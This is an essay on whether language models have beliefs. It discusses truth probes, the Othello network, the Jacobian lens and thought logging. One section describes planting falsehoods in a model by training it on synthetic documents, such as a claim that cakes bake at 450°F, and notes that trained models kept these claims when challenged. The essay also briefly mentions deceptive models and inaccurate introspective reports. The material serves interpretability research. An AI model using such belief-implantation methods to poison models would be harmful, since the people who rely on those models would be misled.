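A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers. Its layers update these lists one after another, and the model predicts the next token from the last of them. A probe receives one of these lists and has to classify the text behind it without seeing the text. To train a probe for truth, researchers give the model many sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and record its activity at one layer. The simplest probes multiply each number by a weight and add up the results:

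score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

The probe turns this score into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until most true sentences get a probability near 1 and most false ones get a probability near 0.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use a toy example that represents each sentence by two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and so as a point on a plane. Suppose true sentences about cities lie near (3, 1) and false ones near (1, 3). A probe that computes h₁ − h₂ gives them scores of about 2 and −2, which convert to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The score increases along the direction from the false sentences to the true ones.

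A successful probe shows that the model's internal states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A mechanic can tell from an engine's sound how fast it is turning, although the engine doesn't use the sound. A complicated probe may even compute the answer from cruder information in the model, as a mechanic might work out the car's speed from the sound of its engine.

### What a belief-like state would have to do

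Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that a state inside a model should meet, at least to some degree, before we treat it as a belief. They don't claim that every belief must be an internal state, but they look inside models because they doubt that we can learn enough from a model's behavior. We can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting her choose which one will win her a dollar if it happens, but we can't pay a model. Smolin and Wilder could later predict capable models' answers about bets from a single estimate, so behavior has turned out to be more informative than Herrmann and Levinstein expected.

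Herrmann and Levinstein require a probe to be accurate about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise these "beliefs" would not help to explain why the model performs so well. But in any collection of well-established facts, the true statements tend to share other properties, such as being easy to check online or being believed by most Westerners, and a probe could learn one of those instead. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. A probe that detected only whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would do about as badly, because it would classify each affirmative sentence correctly and its negation incorrectly.

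Coherence requires that a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts, that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its verdict, and that the method also works for combinations of sentences. We can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues used a version of coherence to train probes, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that these probes also made mistakes on negated sentences. Coherence is also too easy to satisfy, since what most Westerners believe, or what would be true in some other possible world, may be just as coherent as the truth.

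Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for different subjects. In the toy example, suppose that true sentences about plants lie near (3, 3) and false ones near (1, 1). The probe for cities then gives both a score of 0 and can't tell them apart, because the direction of truth for plants is at right angles to the one for cities. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found something like this in real models, where even affirmative and negative sentences about cities seemed to have different directions of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. They admit that the requirement is pragmatic, since a model could keep track of the truth piecemeal, in a way that is hard to decode. A realist should reject it as a condition for having beliefs, because whether a dog has a belief doesn't depend on how easily we can find it.

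The requirement of use is that the model relies on the state when deciding what to write. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day recommends the umbrella. We then shift its internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If it now recommends the newspaper, we have evidence that it was using what the probe found. In a simpler test, Marks and Tegmark altered the activity that seemed to encode truth and checked whether the model still classified sentences correctly. Use is harder to test in general, because what a model should do with a belief depends on what else is going on inside it. Even a model that is trying to deceive us does better if its beliefs are true.

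Cummins would care most about use, since he denied that a rule the system merely executes counts as a belief. We often ascribe beliefs without checking any of the four, as in Malcolm's example of the man who felt for his keys.

### The board inside an Othello network

Researchers can test much more easily whether a model uses an internal state when they know exactly what should follow from that state. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves. They used probes to read from its activity which discs were on which squares. They then altered the activity so that a disc seemed to have the other color, and the network's predictions shifted toward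 moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The network has a state that corresponds to the board, can be wrong, and affects its predictions in the right way, which is what a realist would hope to find. Cummins could call this state an explicit representation. But by the standard of Hofweber and colleagues it may not be a belief, because the researchers trained the network only to predict moves.

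Dennett could say even before these experiments that the network "knows" which moves are legal, and treat Li's discovery as an explanation of how it does this. Malcolm would probably not say that the network thinks a disc is black. The people at the window saw a dog chase a cat, but the network only lists squares, and finding a state inside it doesn't make its behavior any richer.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that very simple probes of the Othello network worked well if they classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. When White is about to move, "the disc is black" and "the disc is the opponent's" describe the same disc, but the second seems closer to how the network keeps track of it. Davidson thought that if a creature has no language, its behavior can't settle such questions about how it thinks of a tree.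 The Othello result suggests that evidence from inside a system can sometimes help when behavior doesn't.

### Facts implanted by training

A language model can use a fact in many more ways than the Othello network can use a disc. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of giving a model false information. For the first, they had a language model write tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took a falsehood for granted. They then trained another model on 40,000 of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the falsehood in a model's prompt and editing the parts of the network that seemed to store the fact. Their 24 falsehoods ranged from plausible news (that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries) to absurdities (that gravity follows an inverse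 cube law).

One of the falsehoods was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that really believed this should use it as well as repeat it. The researchers therefore asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Trained and prompted models used most of the implanted claims in these tasks, while edited models used them much less.

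The two successful methods gave different results when the models were challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe". They also had a second model argue against the falsehood for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but trained models usually kept it unless it was absurd, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Another model that had learned the falsehood about cakes recalled during its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, but still decided on 450°F. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that special training makes models somewhat better at keeping prompted falsehoods, but they still give them up when challenged over several turns.

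To count as a belief in Cummins's sense, though, the model's claim about cakes should survive bad arguments but give way to good evidence. The chimpanzees that saw a stone come out of the rattling box changed their choice, which was part of the case for saying that they had believed there was food in it. A model that kept its claim whatever anyone showed it would be more like the chess program that keeps bringing out its queen after a hundred defeats.

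Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal states, using ordinary true and false statements, and applied them to the implanted claims. In both prompted and trained models, the probes generally classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false, except when the falsehood was absurd. Anyone who relied on these probes alone would have concluded that the prompted models believed what they had been told, although many of them abandoned it after a short argument. Perhaps the probes detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, and a model could treat a supposition or a story that way too.

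A stricter test separated the claims better. The researchers implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained probes to distinguish true from false on 59 of these subjects, then tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events too recent to be in the model's original training data and three of the five conceivable ones about earlier events.

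Slocum and colleagues warn against inferring that a model disbelieves whatever these probes can detect. The artificial documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that. A person may likewise remember that she learned a fact from a strange book and believe it anyway. But the probe also relied on features that are active when a model reads about hypothetical situations, so some of the falsehoods may have been closer to suppositions than to beliefs.

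It is hardest to say whether a model believes the claim about gravity. A model trained on this claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could also pick out the law as false when asked to find the error in a passage stating it. Dennett could say that the model's behavior fits one pattern when it solves problems and another when it critiques the passage, and that no further fact decides between them. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case. A realist might say that the model has stored both the inverse cube law and the correct inverse square law, and that the prompt determines which one it uses. To show this, he would need to find both laws inside the model, and that would still not tell him which one it believes.

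Malcolm would ask what we'd say about a person in the same position. If a student used the inverse cube law in her homework and crossed it out in someone else's essay, we would want to know whether she had misunderstood the homework or was playing along with her teacher. We would find out by looking at more of what she says and does. The same approach would help with the model, though its conversations are the only behavior we could examine.

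### Words a model does not say

Researchers who use probes decide in advance what to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked instead for whatever a model is ready to put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change in the activity at a given layer would change the activity at the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They average this effect over a thousand passages to get a table of numbers, J. If h is the current activity and W is the model's own table for converting its final activity into words, then, apart from a rescaling step,

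word scores = W × J × h.

A word gets a high score if activity like this tends, across many contexts, to make the model say that word sooner or later. Averaging across contexts picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, not only what it is about to say here. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the activity that the highest-scoring words account for. It usually contains about 25 words at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

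In one experiment the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the component of the activity for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 70 percent of the time. Swapping the hidden word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the swaps did not work because the component for "ant" already contained a "6".

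The same component can also serve different purposes. Replacing the component for "France" with the one for "China" could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This resembles Evans's requirement that a thinker be able to recombine concepts freely, but such swaps worked only some of the time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

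Another experiment distinguishes using information from being ready to state it. Language models can break lines of text at about the right width, so they must keep track of how long a line is. The researchers gave the model a passage with three different tasks, and each time replaced any number in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Number words in the J-space | Normal result | Result after the swap |
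|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right width | No change |
| Say how long the line is | Yes | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | "F" | "S" |

The model had the information in all three tasks, but the information entered the J-space only when the model had to state the number or reason with it.

Even a word that the lens reveals may have no effect on the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping it for "French" made the model name the wrong language and give "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but when continuing the text it still wrote fluent Spanish. It was therefore not relying on that state to choose the language it wrote in, though someone who had only decoded "Spanish" might have concluded that it was.

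### Whether the model has the thought that p

Malcolm's distinction fits the line-length experiment well. When the model breaks a line in the right place, we might say that it "thinks the line is nearly full", much as the friend says that the man thinks his keys are in his pocket. When someone asks how long the line is, the model comes up with a number that it can state and reason with. This is more like *having the thought that* the line is 46 characters long.

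Cummins would distinguish these cases differently, because information missing from the J-space can still be explicit. Earlier research found that models represent the length of a line elsewhere in their activity, so the model may use an explicit representation that it isn't ready to put into words. "Spider" is also a good candidate for an explicit representation, since the model uses it as a step toward the number of legs.

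Malcolm tied unspoken thoughts to the ability to report them later. A model can report its written reasoning by rereading it, but in the experiments on reporting, the model had to report something that was not in the text. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the component for "lightning" to its activity while it was reading the question. In most such trials, the model named the implanted word when it came to say what it had detected, and the implant did not make it say the word earlier.

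But the same experiment shows why such reports need checking. When the researchers implanted nothing and began the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" had appeared in the J-space while the model was reading the question, so the report correctly identified the word but was wrong about where it came from. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add that when researchers in an earlier study asked a model how it had added two numbers, its explanation had little to do with how it had done so.

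Having the thought *that* p also requires more than having some of the words in p ready. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the J-space as a "bag of concepts". If a model read Malcolm's story and the lens showed "dog", "cat" and "maple", we could not tell whether the model represented that the cat was up the maple, that the dog thought so, or only that somebody had asked. The swaps are better evidence of something closer to a complete thought, because replacing "spider" with "ant" has the effect we would expect if the model had concluded that the animal is a spider. But the question supplies most of that thought, and the experiment doesn't show whether anything in the model joins "spider" to "the animal that spins webs" as a sentence does.

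Gurnee and colleagues argue that models have a small set of representations that they can report, bring up on request and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of processing that they can't report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to the difference between deliberately planning a shopping trip and adjusting one's posture without noticing. The researchers developed the comparison from global workspace theory, which says that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. Their claim is functional, and they take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

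The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop that theory, go further. They hold that being conscious of something is just having it in the workspace, and that nothing therefore rules out a conscious machine in principle. They call the finding a landmark but urge caution, because the model has no body, no lasting memory of events and almost none of the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in a brain. Most of the experiments are Anthropic's studies of its own models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download.

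Dennett called this sort of influence "fame in the brain", and Dehaene and Naccache apply the phrase to the J-space. For Dennett, a content is conscious to the extent that it affects what the system goes on to say and do, so he would not look for a further moment at which the model "really" has the thought. Malcolm would give less weight to a state that researchers can find only with a table of averages. He could accept that "spider" helped to produce the answer and still deny that the model had a thought about spiders, because on his view we learn what "having a thought" means from people's lives and conversations, not from what happens inside them.

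When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model became much worse at mathematical problems if it had to answer at once, but it did much better if it could write out the steps. Writing "so that makes 42" seems to partly replace the unspoken "42" that the model would otherwise need. This is evidence that such sentences can be part of how the model reaches its answer.

### A list of everything a system thinks

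In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system. It would take a description of an AI system's algorithm, perhaps with facts about the AI's surroundings, and produce a running list of the AI's propositional attitudes. An extended version would also record which mechanisms are responsible for each attitude. Chalmers points out that for people we have only piecemeal methods, based mostly on behavior.

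It is hard to know what such a log should leave out. If it included every tacit belief, such as those about the number of planets, it would never end. A log of only explicit representations would be shorter, but it would omit many things that people can truly be said to believe. It would also miss Cummins's inexplicit information, although Chalmers's suggestion of including facts about the environment might help where some of that information lies there.

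A deeper objection is that these methods assume the sentence-like contents they report. A thought log consists of that-clauses, so it will describe any system as having thoughts that fit them. A truth probe is trained on sentences that people have labeled true or false, and can only classify other sentences. The Jacobian lens can only name concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions) shows up as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may favor representations tied to words because words are all they produce, but acknowledge that their method may have missed other kinds. Herrmann and Levinstein note that most attempts to find beliefs in models have used sentences, and suggest studying how a model itself represents possibilities. That approach would be closer to Stalnaker's view of propositions.

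A defender of the measurement account can accept that the sentences belong to the researchers' scale, just as degrees belong to the scale used to report the soup's temperature. An entry in a thought log could then be true even if the system contains nothing like a sentence. Chalmers is also open to counting other kinds of attitude as "generalized" propositional attitudes. The objection is still good against anyone who assumes that the grammar of the log is also in the system, as Frey did with the cat and the locked door.

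Researchers can also test how well their descriptions fit. Probes that described Othello discs as "mine" and "yours" could be simpler than probes that described them as black and white, and from this researchers learned something about the network that neither description had assumed. But such tests compare only descriptions that someone has thought to try. If nobody had tried "mine" and "yours", a log of the network's thoughts could have listed every disc's color correctly and still misled readers about how the network tracks the discs.
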